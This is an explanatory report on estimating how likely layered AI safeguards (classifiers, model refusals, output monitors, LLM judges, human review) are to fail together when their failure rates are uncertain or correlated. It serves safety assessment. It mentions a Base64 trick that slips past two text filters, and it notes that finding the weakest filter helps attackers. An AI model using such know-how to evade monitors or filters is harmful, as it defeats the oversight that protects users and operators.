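# Estimating how likely layered AI safeguards are to fail together when their individual failure rates are uncertain

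## What it means for layered safeguards to fail together

Companies that deploy AI systems usually layer several safeguards against misuse or malfunction, expecting that one will probably catch what another misses. An assessor can estimate the chance that all of them fail by measuring how often each one fails and multiplying the rates. The result shrinks quickly as safeguards are added, but it is correct only if they fail independently, which can't be determined from their individual failure rates.

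### A stack and its layers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. An input classifier, typically a smaller model, first checks the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse, as its developer trained it to do. If it answers anyway, an output monitor checks the text before the user sees it. Finally, the company holds answers on this subject until a human reviewer has read them.

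The automated safeguards in this example are ordinary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. They are more doubtful about human oversight, because a chat service with millions of users makes decisions too quickly for people to check.

Part of the appeal of layering is also that the safeguards check different things. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), input and output filters are good at catching direct policy violations and known attack patterns, but often miss obfuscated or indirect phrasing. Monitors that read the model's internal activations can be harder to fool. But two filters that both read text may share a blind spot. If neither can decode Base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits), a user can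 get past both by writing the request in Base64 and asking for the answer in the same format.

In this report, each safeguard is a *layer*, and the whole set as deployed is the *stack*. A *case* is one occasion when the safeguards are needed, such as a harmful request or a dangerous action by an AI agent. A layer's *failure rate* is the probability that it fails to stop a case. *Joint failure* means that every layer fails on the same case, so the harm gets through.

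### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Engineers call the layering of protections *defence in depth*. According to *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017), the idea had long been used in nuclear safety before a 1988 report, INSAG-3, first described its five levels of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines it as having multiple protections, so that safety can survive the failure of some. Bengio and colleagues add to this by requiring "multiple independent and overlapping layers", though in a real system someone has to establish that the layers are independent.

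The usual picture comes from the psychologist James Reason. His paper *Human error* (2000) compares defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. In this picture, harm normally follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason traced the holes to slips and violations by people working directly with the system and to "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers had introduced long before. Either cause can open holes in several layers at once. In his example, the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems.

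The Swiss cheese drawing makes it easy to miss that one cause can open holes in several safeguards. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that the 2000 version simplifies an earlier one by removing the causal pathways, which leaves no place to show a shared cause. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in its glossary entry, *Swiss Cheese Model*, that the picture may wrongly suggest the holes are independent. Its example is emergency surgery, where one rushed situation can defeat three checks against operating in the wrong place: the X-ray labelling, the marking of the surgical site and the surgeon's earlier meeting with the patient.

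### The product estimate

Two layers are *independent* if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probability that independent layers all fail is the product of their failure rates. The *product estimate* is the product of the layers' failure rates, whether or not the layers are independent.

In an illustrative case, the chatbot's input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, the model complies with 20%, the output monitor misses 5% and the reviewer misses 30%. The product estimate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

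Recent writing on AI safeguards gives this calculation in several forms, usually with the condition that the safeguards fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the arithmetical claim behind layering, to be corrected where failures are not independent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the same product for a system meant to keep AI agents within the law, and adds that correlated failures make the reduction in risk smaller.

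For any stack, independent or not, the exact joint failure rate is the first layer's failure rate multiplied by each later layer's failure rate on the cases that earlier layers let through. The product estimate uses each layer's overall failure rate instead, which may be different because the cases that get through may be unusual. If the 10% of requests that the classifier misses are mostly well disguised, the model might comply with half of them, the monitor might then miss 40% of the answers, and the reviewer might miss 60% of what is left. Joint failure is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 1.2%, which is forty times the product estimate, even though every layer's overall failure rate can be the same as before.

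Testing layers in pairs can miss dependence among three or more. Suppose two layers each fail half the time, independently of each other, and a third fails exactly when the other two both fail or both hold. Any two of these layers fail independently, but all three fail together in a quarter of cases. Multiplying their individual failure rates would give only an eighth.

Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten techniques fail together, the probability is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection. The probability of harm differs by a factor of a billion between the two cases, even though the individual failure rates are the same. Dung and Mai also compare the ten techniques with a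 single technique that fails 1% of the time. The ten are far safer than the single technique if their failures are independent, but ten times more likely to allow harm if their failures are perfectly correlated.

### Limits that need no assumption

The failure rates alone give an upper bound on the probability of joint failure. It can't exceed the failure rate of the best layer, because every joint failure is also a failure of that layer. In the chatbot example, the bound is the output monitor's 5%.

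The probability of joint failure also has a lower bound. A layer with failure rate p stops a share 1 − p of cases. If no two layers stop the same case, the shares they stop add up, and the share that gets past all n layers is the sum of the failure rates minus (n − 1). If that number is negative, the lower bound is zero. The chatbot's failure rates sum to 0.65, well below 3, so its layers could in principle stop every case if they covered one another's gaps perfectly. Joint failure can therefore be less likely than it would be if the layers failed independently. For this stack, its probability is between 0 and 5%, and the product estimate of 0.03% is close to the bottom of that range.

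Weak layers have a high minimum rate of failing together. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots, gives an attack success rate above 90% for a single layer. If two layers each let through 90% of attacks, at least 80% of attacks will get through both, even if the layers' failures overlap as little as possible.

These limits also provide a quick check on corrections for dependence. *CivicShield* multiplies bypass rates, says the independence assumption needs critical examination, and offers a formula that moves from the product to the failure rate of the "worst layer" as a correlation parameter ρ rises from 0 to 1. If "worst" means the layer attackers bypass most often, the formula can give a joint failure rate above the upper limit, though this error is at least on the cautious side. For two layers with illustrative failure rates of 1% and 30%, joint failure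 cannot exceed 1%, but the formula's estimate passes 1% when ρ is about 0.26 and reaches 30% when ρ is 1.

### Every layer, any layer or a majority

The probability that all layers fail together is the right thing to calculate only if harm requires every layer to fail. Some sets of safeguards appear to meet this condition, but harm can occur without every layer failing.

Suppose the chatbot's output monitor cannot block anything and only sends suspicious answers to the human reviewer, who sees nothing else. A harmful answer then gets through this stage if either the monitor or the reviewer misses it. If their failure rates are 5% and 30% and their failures are independent, the pair fails 33.5% of the time, rather than the 1.5% obtained by multiplying the two rates. The whole stack's failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.67%, although the quality of each component is unchanged.

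A third arrangement is a vote. For example, three AI reviewers might decide by majority whether an agent's action may go ahead. A harmful action then gets through only if at least two of the three fail. The table gives illustrative figures for three layers that each fail 10% of the time.

| Harm occurs when | Independent layers | Layers that always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| every layer fails | 0.1% | 10% |
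| at least two of the three fail | 2.8% | 10% |
| any one layer fails | 27.1% | 10% |

Correlation between failures makes harm much more likely when every layer must fail for harm to occur, and less likely when any single failure is enough. An assessor therefore has to work out which arrangement applies before judging whether correlation raises or lowers the risk.

There is some evidence on how much dependence between failures reduces the benefit of majority voting. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half the reliability gain expected under independence. The paper is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed,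 and it concerns ordinary software errors, so the size of the loss may not carry over to safeguards.

### Per request, per attempt or per attacker

A failure rate is a probability per unit, such as one attempt or ten, and published figures use different units. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries at prompt injection, which it describes as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, succeed about half the time. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, that corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per try. If instead half the attackers have a trick that always works and the rest have nothing, the rate is 50% per try, and the ten-try figure is the same. Converting between the units therefore requires knowing whether attempts fail together, which is the same problem that arises with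 layers.

Even if a stack of safeguards fails on only 0.03% of attempts, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 26% chance of getting through at least once.

A layer's failure rate is the share of cases it should stop that it lets through, so requests it should allow are not counted. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, a stack that fails on 0.03% of harmful requests gives three harmful answers per hundred million requests of all kinds. Both figures describe the same stack, but the second looks far more impressive in a report.

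Failure rates must also have the same unit before anyone multiplies them. An input classifier has a failure rate per request, while a reviewer who looks at a user's whole history has one per account, so multiplying the two doesn't give the probability of any particular event.

### The covariance identity

One piece of algebra describes how far the product estimate is off. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure probabilities of two layers, and let both vary, in a sense that the next paragraphs make precise. Write m₁ and m₂ for their averages, and d₁ and d₂ for the deviations from those averages, so that p₁ = m₁ + d₁ and p₂ = m₂ + d₂. Multiplying out gives

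p₁p₂ = m₁m₂ + m₁d₂ + m₂d₁ + d₁d₂.

Now take the average of both sides. Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish, and what remains is

average of p₁p₂ = m₁m₂ + average of d₁d₂.

The last term is the *covariance* of p₁ and p₂. It is positive if they tend to be above or below their averages together, negative if one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero if there is no such tendency or if either never varies. The average of the product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The product of the averages is the product estimate, so the covariance is that estimate's error.

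A layer's failure rate may be an average over different cases. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy to spot, and each of two layers misses 1% of those and 19% of the rest. Each layer then has an overall failure rate of 10%, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimated joint failure rate of 1%. The true rate is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is 1.81%. The extra 0.81% is the covariance. If the second layer's two miss rates were swapped, so that it was strong where the first was weak, the covariance would be −0.81% and the joint failure rate only 0.19%. Variation between cases is enough to produce positive covariance even when nothing else connects the layers. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who proved it for independently developed versions of a program.

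p₁p₂ is the probability of joint failure on a given case only if the layers fail independently on that case. This condition holds whenever one layer is a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same input, because its failure probability on that input is either 0 or 1. With more than two layers, one can treat the first two as a single layer with failure probability p₁p₂ and apply the identity again to that layer and the third.

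The average can also be taken over possibilities that an assessor is unsure about. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) is in circulation. Each layer fails 1% of the time without the jailbreak and 19% of the time with it. The average chance that both layers fail is again 1.81%. In the example with easy and hard requests, 1.81% of harmful requests get through. Here the actual rate is either 0.01% or 3.61%, and 1.81% is the assessor's average over the two.

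## Unequal layers, and not knowing which one is weakest

Safeguard layers rarely have equal failure rates. If the layers fail independently and an assessor has measured each one, multiplying the rates gives the exact probability that all of them fail together. But the assessor may have only the average rate, or may know the rates but not which layer each one belongs to. In both cases, using the average for every layer overestimates the probability of joint failure when the rates are unequal.

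### The same average, spread unevenly

As an illustration, suppose one stack has three independent layers that each fail 30% of the time, and another has three that fail 60%, 20% and 10% of the time. The average failure rate is 30% in both, so each stack averages 0.9 layer failures per case.

| Outcome on one case | Rates 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Rates 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| all three layers fail | 2.7% | 1.2% |
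| at least two layers fail | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| at least one layer fails | 65.7% | 71.2% |

The unequal stack is less than half as likely to fail completely, even though one of its layers misses most of what it should stop. If two layers have failure rates m + d and m − d, the product of the rates is m² − d², so for a given average m, any gap between them lowers the product. With more layers, replacing two different rates with their average raises the product and leaves the overall average unchanged. Repeating this step brings all the rates towards equality, so equal rates give the highest product. This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product, and it is below the ordinary average unless all the rates are equal.

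The same argument explains why the last row of the table changes in the opposite direction. The probability that every layer holds is the product of the layers' success rates, which is also highest when the rates are equal (34.3% for the equal stack and 28.8% for the unequal one). Spreading the rates out therefore makes it less likely that all the layers hold or that all of them fail, and the probability that exactly one fails rises from 44.1% to 53.6%.

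Weakening one layer still makes a stack more likely to fail if the other layers stay the same. If one layer in the equal stack went from a 30% failure rate to 60%, joint failure would double to 5.4%. The comparison with the unequal stack holds the average failure rate fixed, so its 60% layer comes with two that fail less than 30% of the time.

Textbook examples with equal failure rates thus give the highest chance of joint failure for a given average rate. If five of Dung and Mai's ten independent techniques failed 19% of the time and the other five 1%, the average would still be 10%, but all ten would be about 4,000 times less likely to fail together.

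It's safer to list each layer's failure rate than to summarise the stack in a single rate, because the right single rate depends on what counts as harm. For layers with failure rates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the geometric mean is about 0.229. Using that rate for all three layers gives the correct 1.2% chance that they all fail, but puts the chance that at least one fails at 54% instead of 71%. A rate of 0.34 gives the correct 71%, but puts the chance that all three fail at 3.9%, more than three times too high.

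### Hoeffding's theorem

The arithmetic above covers the cases where all layers must fail and where one failure is enough. Votes and other thresholds need a more general result, which comes from Hoeffding's *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (1956). Hoeffding studied how the distribution of the number of successes in n independent trials can vary when each trial has its own probability of success and the expected number of successes is fixed. For safeguards, a trial is one layer facing the case, and a "success" is that layer failing.

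Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, state the theorem as a comparison with a set of trials that all have the average probability. Write λ for the expected number of failing layers, which is the sum of the failure rates. For independent layers with λ fixed:

- if j is at least λ + 1, the probability that j or more layers fail is highest when the rates are equal;
- if j is at most λ, that probability is lowest when the rates are equal;
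- if j is between λ and λ + 1, the theorem gives no direction.

In the example, λ is 0.9, so the theorem covers "at least two" and "all three" but not "at least one", which the argument from success rates covers.

In majority votes, such as the one among three AI reviewers, the effect of unequal miss rates depends on λ. Unequal rates make the vote safer when the reviewers are good, with λ at or below 1, and less safe when they are bad. For example, if three reviewers each miss 70% of harmful actions, the vote misses 78.4% of them, but if the reviewers miss 90%, 90% and 30%, which is the same average, the vote misses 86.4%. At an average of 50%, unequal rates can help or hurt. The vote misses half of harmful actions when the reviewers are equal, 46.8% when their miss rates are 90%, 30% and 30%, and 53.2% when they are 70%, 70% and 10%.

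Hoeffding also proved a version for harm that comes in degrees. If each additional failing layer adds more harm than the one before, expected harm is greatest when the rates are all equal. (The technical condition is that harm is a strictly convex function of the number of failures.)

The theorem assumes that the layers fail independently. Even without independence, the stack can't fail more often than its best layer, and for a given average this upper limit is highest when all the rates are equal. It is 30% for the equal stack and 10% for the unequal one. But unequal rates can't make up for dependence, because an unequal stack whose failures overlap completely would reach its 10% limit, well above the 2.7% of three equal independent layers.

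### Known rates in an unknown order

Suppose a contractor tests two filters that fail independently and reports that one misses 40% of harmful requests and the other 2% (illustrative figures), but the labels get lost. The assessor can't tell which filter is weaker, so the estimated failure rate for each is 21%, the average of the two. Multiplying 0.21 by 0.21 gives a joint failure rate of 4.4%, but the true rate is 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8%, whichever filter is weaker.

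The estimate is wrong because it includes the possibility that both filters are weak, which the assessor can rule out because the contractor found one weak filter and one strong one. Multiplying the two averages assumes that each filter has an even chance of being weak, regardless of the other. Under that assumption, both filters are weak a quarter of the time. When they are, they fail together on 16% of requests, which contributes 4 of the estimate's 4.4 percentage points.

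When one rate is 0.19 above its average, the other is always 0.19 below, so their covariance is −0.19², or −3.6 percentage points. By the covariance identity, adding this to 4.4% gives the correct joint failure rate of 0.8%. The 4.4% estimate is also impossible because it exceeds the upper limit of 2%, the failure rate of the better filter.

Partial knowledge reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the assessor is 90% sure that A is the weak filter, the estimated failure rates are 36.2% for A and 5.8% for B, and their product is 2.1%. If the assessor is certain, the product falls to 0.8%. The filters are the same in both cases, so the lower estimate isn't evidence that the stack has become safer.

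With more than two layers, the error for the whole stack is in the same direction. Each layer's apparent rate is a blend of the true rates. The blended rates add up to the same total as the true rates but are less spread out, so their product is at least as high. This holds even if the assessor thinks some orders are more likely than others.

Sometimes a case meets only some of the layers, so the assessor needs the joint failure rate of that subset. If every order of the failure rates is equally likely, multiplying the layers' average rates still gives an estimate that is too high or exactly right. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, showed that this kind of symmetry produces negative association, which roughly means that when some of the quantities are high, the others tend to be low. *Negatively Associated Random Variables* (2025)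 gives a computer-checked proof for randomly ordered lists. Suppose three layers have failure rates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 in an unknown order, and a request meets two of them. Multiplying the average rates gives 9%, but the correct figure, averaged over the possible pairs, is 6.7%.

If some orders are more likely than others, this can fail for a subset of the layers. Suppose layers A, B and C have failure rates of either 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, with equal chance. A and B are then either both at their worse rates or both at their better ones. Multiplying their average rates gives a 6% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 7%. An assessor estimating the risk for requests that skip C would have to correct upwards, even though the only doubt is about which layer has which rate.

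An assessor may have even less information. Suppose someone runs 100 harmful requests through each of two filters and records 42 misses in total, but not how many each filter missed. Ignoring sampling error, the average miss rate is 21%, but the split could be anything from 21 and 21 to 42 and 0. Multiplying the two filters' rates therefore gives a joint failure rate between zero and 4.4%. Squaring the average gives the highest of these values, which an assessor could reasonably publish if they labeled it an upper limit.

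### When it matters which layer is weak

If every request is checked by both filters, the probability that both fail doesn't depend on which one is weak. But in real systems, some requests often skip a filter. Suppose 10% of harmful requests arrive through an older interface that has only filter A. The system's overall failure rate is then 4.7% if A is the weak filter and 0.9% if it is the strong one, so someone who doesn't know which filter is weak could misjudge the risk by a factor of about five.

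If a single failure is enough for harm, the order again has no effect on the probability, which is 41.2% either way. But ignoring the order and giving both layers the average rate of 21% now underestimates the risk, at 37.6%, instead of overestimating it. Nearly all of the risk comes from the weak layer. Reducing its failure rate from 40% to 10% would lower the total to 11.8%, while making the strong layer perfect would only lower it to 40%.

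Knowing which filter is weaker can also help an attacker. If the two filters guard separate routes, an attacker who picks a route at random gets through 21% of the time on average, while one who has found the weaker filter gets through 40% of the time.

Knowing which filter is weakest probably matters most often when someone has money for repairs. Suppose a repair lowers a filter's failure rate to 10% if it is above that, and otherwise has no effect. Repairing the weak filter reduces joint failure from 0.8% to 0.2%, while repairing the strong one leaves it at 0.8%. If an engineer picks a filter at random, joint failure averages 0.5%.

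Finding the weak filter first therefore lowers the average failure rate by 0.3 percentage points, or 3,000 fewer harmful answers per million harmful requests. A test that picks the right filter 80% of the time would bring the average to 0.32%, which captures most of the benefit. Repairing both filters gives 0.2% without a test, so the test is only worth buying if it costs less than a second repair.

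### Proportional cuts and their cost

The order matters in the repair example because the repair has a fixed target. If the repair instead halved the failure rate of whichever filter received it, the combined failure rate would be 0.4% either way, since 0.2 × 0.02 and 0.4 × 0.01 are equal.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive and recover. It writes the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c·g·e, where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three factors halves p. So the paper recommends deciding where to spend by asking which factor could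 be halved the most times with the available resources, regardless of which is largest.

When every layer has to fail for the stack to fail, a cut of a given number of percentage points helps most in the layer that is already strongest. Reducing c by 0.1 reduces p by 0.1·g·e, which is a lot if the other layers are weak and very little if they are strong. In the filter example, improving the weak filter by one point, from 40% to 39%, lowers joint failure from 0.8% to 0.78%. Improving the strong filter by one point, from 2% to 1%, lowers joint failure from 0.8% to 0.4%, a reduction twenty times as large.

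A one-point improvement may be much harder to achieve in a filter that already catches 98% of requests. That filter has to catch one more request in every hundred to halve its failure rate, while the weak filter has to catch 20 more. Which is easier depends on why each filter misses requests. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect the failure rate of a layer that nearly always fails to be hard to halve. They give the example of a large asteroid. Once one has caused a catastrophe, the catastrophe will very probably become global, and response efforts can do little about it, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

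Costs also rise as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the first halving of a classifier's failure rate costs $50,000, the first halving of a reviewer's costs $200,000, and each further halving of either costs twice as much as the last. The first $150,000 should all go to the classifier, because it pays for two halvings there and wouldn't cover even one for the reviewer. The next halving costs $200,000 for either layer, so money beyond that point should be divided between them. For this reason, the paper concludes that a large budget should be spread across every layer with a decent chance of stopping the risk, while a small one may be best spent on a single layer.

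Because g and e are conditional probabilities, the formula holds even if the layers aren't independent. But the advice about halving works only if they are close to independent, since halving c halves p only if g and e stay the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge not considering interactions between layers, and in AI safeguards these interactions can cancel the whole benefit.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a stack that checks an AI agent's proposed actions with a set of pattern-matching rules and several language models that act as judges. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, a cut of one fifth. If nothing else had changed, joint failures of the rules and any three of the judges should also have fallen by a fifth. They did not fall at all, because at least one judge in each group of three had already caught every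 action that the new rules caught. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when tested alone, caught two or three that had got past each group of three judges. (These counts treat sending an action to a human as a miss.) The result shows that reducing one layer's own failure rate can leave joint failures unchanged, but the numbers are small and come from one set of added rules, so they don't show how often this happens.

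### How stable is the ranking?

Before trying to find the weakest layer, an assessor should check whether it is the same layer across different test sets. The same paper suggests it may not be. Its rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions on two test sets but 52.9% on a third, which covered cloud systems and other areas that the rules did not target.

The judges' ranking also changed. In one collection of verdicts, the judge from the Claude Sonnet line missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions, while the Opus and Haiku judges missed 59 each. In another collection with different model versions, Sonnet missed 21, Haiku missed 49 and Opus missed 72. (A referral to a human counts as a catch.) Sonnet went from weakest of the three to strongest, so an engineer who used the first ranking to decide which judge to repair would have chosen the wrong one for the second collection. The paper attributes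 most of Sonnet's change to the model version, but the way the verdicts were collected also affected the counts.

Guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful, have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten of them and finds that the best one depends on the measure. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts that did not come from public datasets. ShieldGemma-2B lost 20.7 percentage points of accuracy when given a generic prompt instead of the one that suited it best. Because accuracy can also count harmless text that a model wrongly blocks, these figures are not failure rates and can't be multiplied directly to estimate the chance that all layers fail. They still suggest that a ranking from one public benchmark may be unreliable.

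A ranking of the layers is worth obtaining if it is based on the versions, prompts and kinds of case that the deployed stack will face. Otherwise the engineer may be choosing which layer to repair almost at random, and a repair that would help any layer it is applied to is more attractive.

### Asking which way a doubt points

Raising the product estimate to be cautious is a mistake when the uncertainty is about which layer is weaker. Assessors may do it anyway because they know the estimate can be too low. For the two filters, doubling the 4.4% estimate gives 8.8%, eleven times the true rate.

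The inflated figure can also lead engineers to spend money on repairs that might do more good elsewhere. An engineer who believes that each filter fails 21% of the time will expect that cutting one filter's failure rate to 10% will reduce joint failure from 4.4% to 2.1%, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. Repairing a filter without knowing which is weaker would gain only 0.3 points.

For two layers, the covariance of their failure rates determines whether the product estimate is too high or too low. This covariance is one quarter of the result of subtracting the variance of the rates' difference from the variance of their sum, where variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. If the assessor is more uncertain about the difference than about the sum, the covariance is negative and the product estimate is too high. If the assessor is more uncertain about the sum, the estimate is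 too low.

Suppose again that each filter has an even chance of failing 40% or 2% of the time. If exactly one of them is weak, the joint failure rate is 0.8%. If one filter's weakness has no bearing on the other's, the average joint failure rate is 4.4% and needs no correction. If one unknown fact makes both weak or both strong, the average is 8.0%. The assessor's uncertainty about each individual filter is the same in all three cases.

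An estimate of how often two safeguards fail together may need both an upward and a downward correction. An assessor might have the two sets of verdicts from the Claude judges and not know which set better describes the deployed system. Opus did better in the set where Sonnet did worse, so their miss rates have a negative covariance across the two sets. Multiplying their average miss rates gives 1.21%, and accounting for the uncertainty about which set applies lowers this to 1.13%. But in the first set both judges missed 49 of the 560 actions, or 8.75%, which is about five times the product of their miss rates there. The estimate needs a large upward correction because the judges miss the same actions, and uncertainty about which judge is weaker is no reason to increase that correction.

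## Uncertainty that all the layers share

After estimating each layer's failure rate, an assessor should ask whether anything unknown could worsen several of those rates at once. If so, multiplying the rates underestimates the chance that all the layers fail together, often by a large factor.

*Shared uncertainty* is doubt about a fact that affects the failure rates of several layers. An AI stack usually has several possible sources of it. The tests may have included few of the disguised requests that real attackers send, or the graders may have marked harmful answers as safe. Two filters and a monitor may all come from one base model that reads some languages badly. In each case, several layers fail more often than their test results suggest, and repeating the tests won't reveal the problem.

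### Three beliefs about the same layers

In an illustrative stack of three layers, each layer is either sound and misses 2% of harmful requests, or weak and misses 82%. The assessor can't tell which, but gives each layer a 10% chance of being weak. For any given combination of sound and weak layers, the failures are independent. Each layer's average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%, so the product estimate of the chance that all three miss a harmful request is 0.1%.

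Whether that estimate is right depends on how the doubts about the three layers relate to one another.

| What the assessor believes | Chance that all three are weak | Expected joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| The layers' weaknesses are unrelated | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At most one layer is weak | 0% | 0.01% |
| One unknown fact makes all three weak or none | 10% | 5.5% |

Unrelated doubts, however large, leave the product estimate exact, as they did for two filters.

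The assessor might instead know that at most one layer is weak, perhaps because the developer has changed only one of them since the last full test. Then there is a 70% chance that all three are sound and a 30% chance that exactly one is weak. If one layer is weak, the other two must be sound, so the expected joint failure rate is 0.7 × 0.02³ + 0.3 × 0.82 × 0.02², or about 0.01%. The product estimate is ten times too high, for the same reason as in the example of the two filters whose labels got lost.

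Now suppose all three layers come from one base model, and the assessor doesn't know whether that model understands the slang the service's users write in. If it does, all three layers are sound, and if it doesn't, all three are weak. The expected joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³, or 5.5%, which is 55 times the product estimate. Nearly all of that 5.5% comes from the case where the layers are weak.

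Measuring the layers one at a time can't show which row of the table applies, and even testing them together may not. If the test requests contain no slang, all three layers will fail together on about 8 requests in a million, as independence predicts. That result would be accurate for the conditions tested, but how often the layers fail together under other conditions would remain uncertain.

If the testers can get requests in the users' slang, though, they can quickly resolve most of this doubt. If they tried three such requests on a single layer and it caught them all, the chance that the layers are weak would fall from 10% to 0.07%. The shared uncertainty that still has to be estimated after testing is mostly about conditions that nobody has thought of or managed to reproduce.

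The 5.5% is an average over two possible stacks, one that lets through about 8 of every million harmful requests and one that lets through about 551,000. The average is the right figure for expected harm, but someone deciding whether to deploy the stack should see all three numbers, because neither possible stack lets through 5.5%.

### What another layer is worth

A failure of one layer is also evidence about the rest. In the shared example, the layers have a 10% chance of being weak before any failure. Once one layer has missed a request, that chance rises to 82%, because 8.2 percentage points of the 10% failure rate come from the case where the layers are weak. The next layer therefore fails with probability 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02, or 67.6%. If it fails too, the layers are almost certainly weak, and the third fails with probability 81.6%, whereas the product estimate uses 10% for every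 layer.

For the same reason, a fourth layer of the same kind adds little. On its own it would stop 90% of harmful requests on average, but it cuts joint failure by only 18%, from 5.5% to 4.5%. A layer that fails half the time, for reasons unrelated to the slang, is a better addition despite its much worse test result, because it cuts joint failure by 50%, to 2.8%.

That ranking depends on the doubt being shared. If all the layers' weaknesses were unrelated, the fourth layer would cut joint failure from 0.1% to 0.01%, while the unrelated layer that fails half the time would cut it only to 0.05%. But in this example, a 3% chance that one fact governs all the other layers is enough for an assessor to prefer the unrelated layer.

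A developer can also reduce the chance that all three layers are weak, for example by training the base model on more slang. Halving that chance would halve the joint failure rate without adding a layer.

The joint failure rate also depends on how many layers the fact affects. If the slang affects only two of the three, and the third fails independently 10% of the time, joint failure is 6.76% × 10%, or about 0.7%. This is still seven times the product estimate, but an eighth of the figure for three affected layers.

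### Multiply first, then average

All these figures come from the same calculation. It multiplies the layers' failure rates within each condition the stack might be in, then averages the products, weighting each by the probability of its condition. The product estimate does these steps in the wrong order, averaging each layer's rate over the conditions before multiplying.

Published assessments often give too little information to do this properly. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, criticize many established methods for reducing uncertainty to single probability estimates, which hide the underlying assumptions. A table that gives 10% for each of three layers has this problem, because all three beliefs above are consistent with it.

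When n layers share one unknown failure rate X, the expected joint failure rate is the average of Xⁿ, while the product estimate is the nth power of the average of X. The expected rate is always larger if n is at least 2 and X is uncertain. For two layers, by the covariance identity, the difference is exactly the variance of X. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8², or 5.76 percentage points. Adding it to the product estimate of 1% gives an expected joint failure rate of 6.76%.

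If the doubts about the two layers are only partly shared, the variance is multiplied by the correlation between the layers' failure rates (assuming both rates have the same mean and spread). Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the estimated chance that both layers fail from 1% to about 1.6%.

An unknown rate need not have just two possible values. A common choice is the *beta distribution*, which spreads belief over all rates between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. The expected joint failure rate of n layers that share such a rate is

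a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

*A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives a more general version of this formula for several categories of outcome, where the version here has two. For a = 1 and b = 9, the mean failure rate is 10%, and the probability that three layers all fail is 1/10 × 2/11 × 3/12, or 0.45%. Multiplying the three mean rates gives only 0.1%. The second and third factors are higher than 10% because the second layer fails 18% of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails 25% of the time when both have failed.

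Beta(1, 9) roughly describes the beliefs of an assessor who started with no opinion and has seen one miss in ten test cases. Beta(10, 90) roughly describes the beliefs of one who has seen ten misses in a hundred. The table compares these two distributions with a rate known exactly and with the 2% or 82% example. It also extends them to ten layers, the number in Dung and Mai's comparison.

| Belief about the shared failure rate (mean 10%) | Three layers | Ten layers |
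|---|---|---|
| exactly 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.13% | 1 in 460 million |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.45% | 1 in 92,000 |
| 2% or 82% | 5.5% | 1 in 73 |

With three layers, ordinary sampling error is a fairly mild problem, and a hundred test cases nearly remove it. The large errors come from a small probability that the layers are very bad, and these errors grow with every layer added. With ten layers, the estimated probability that they all fail together is still about 22 times too low after a hundred test cases.

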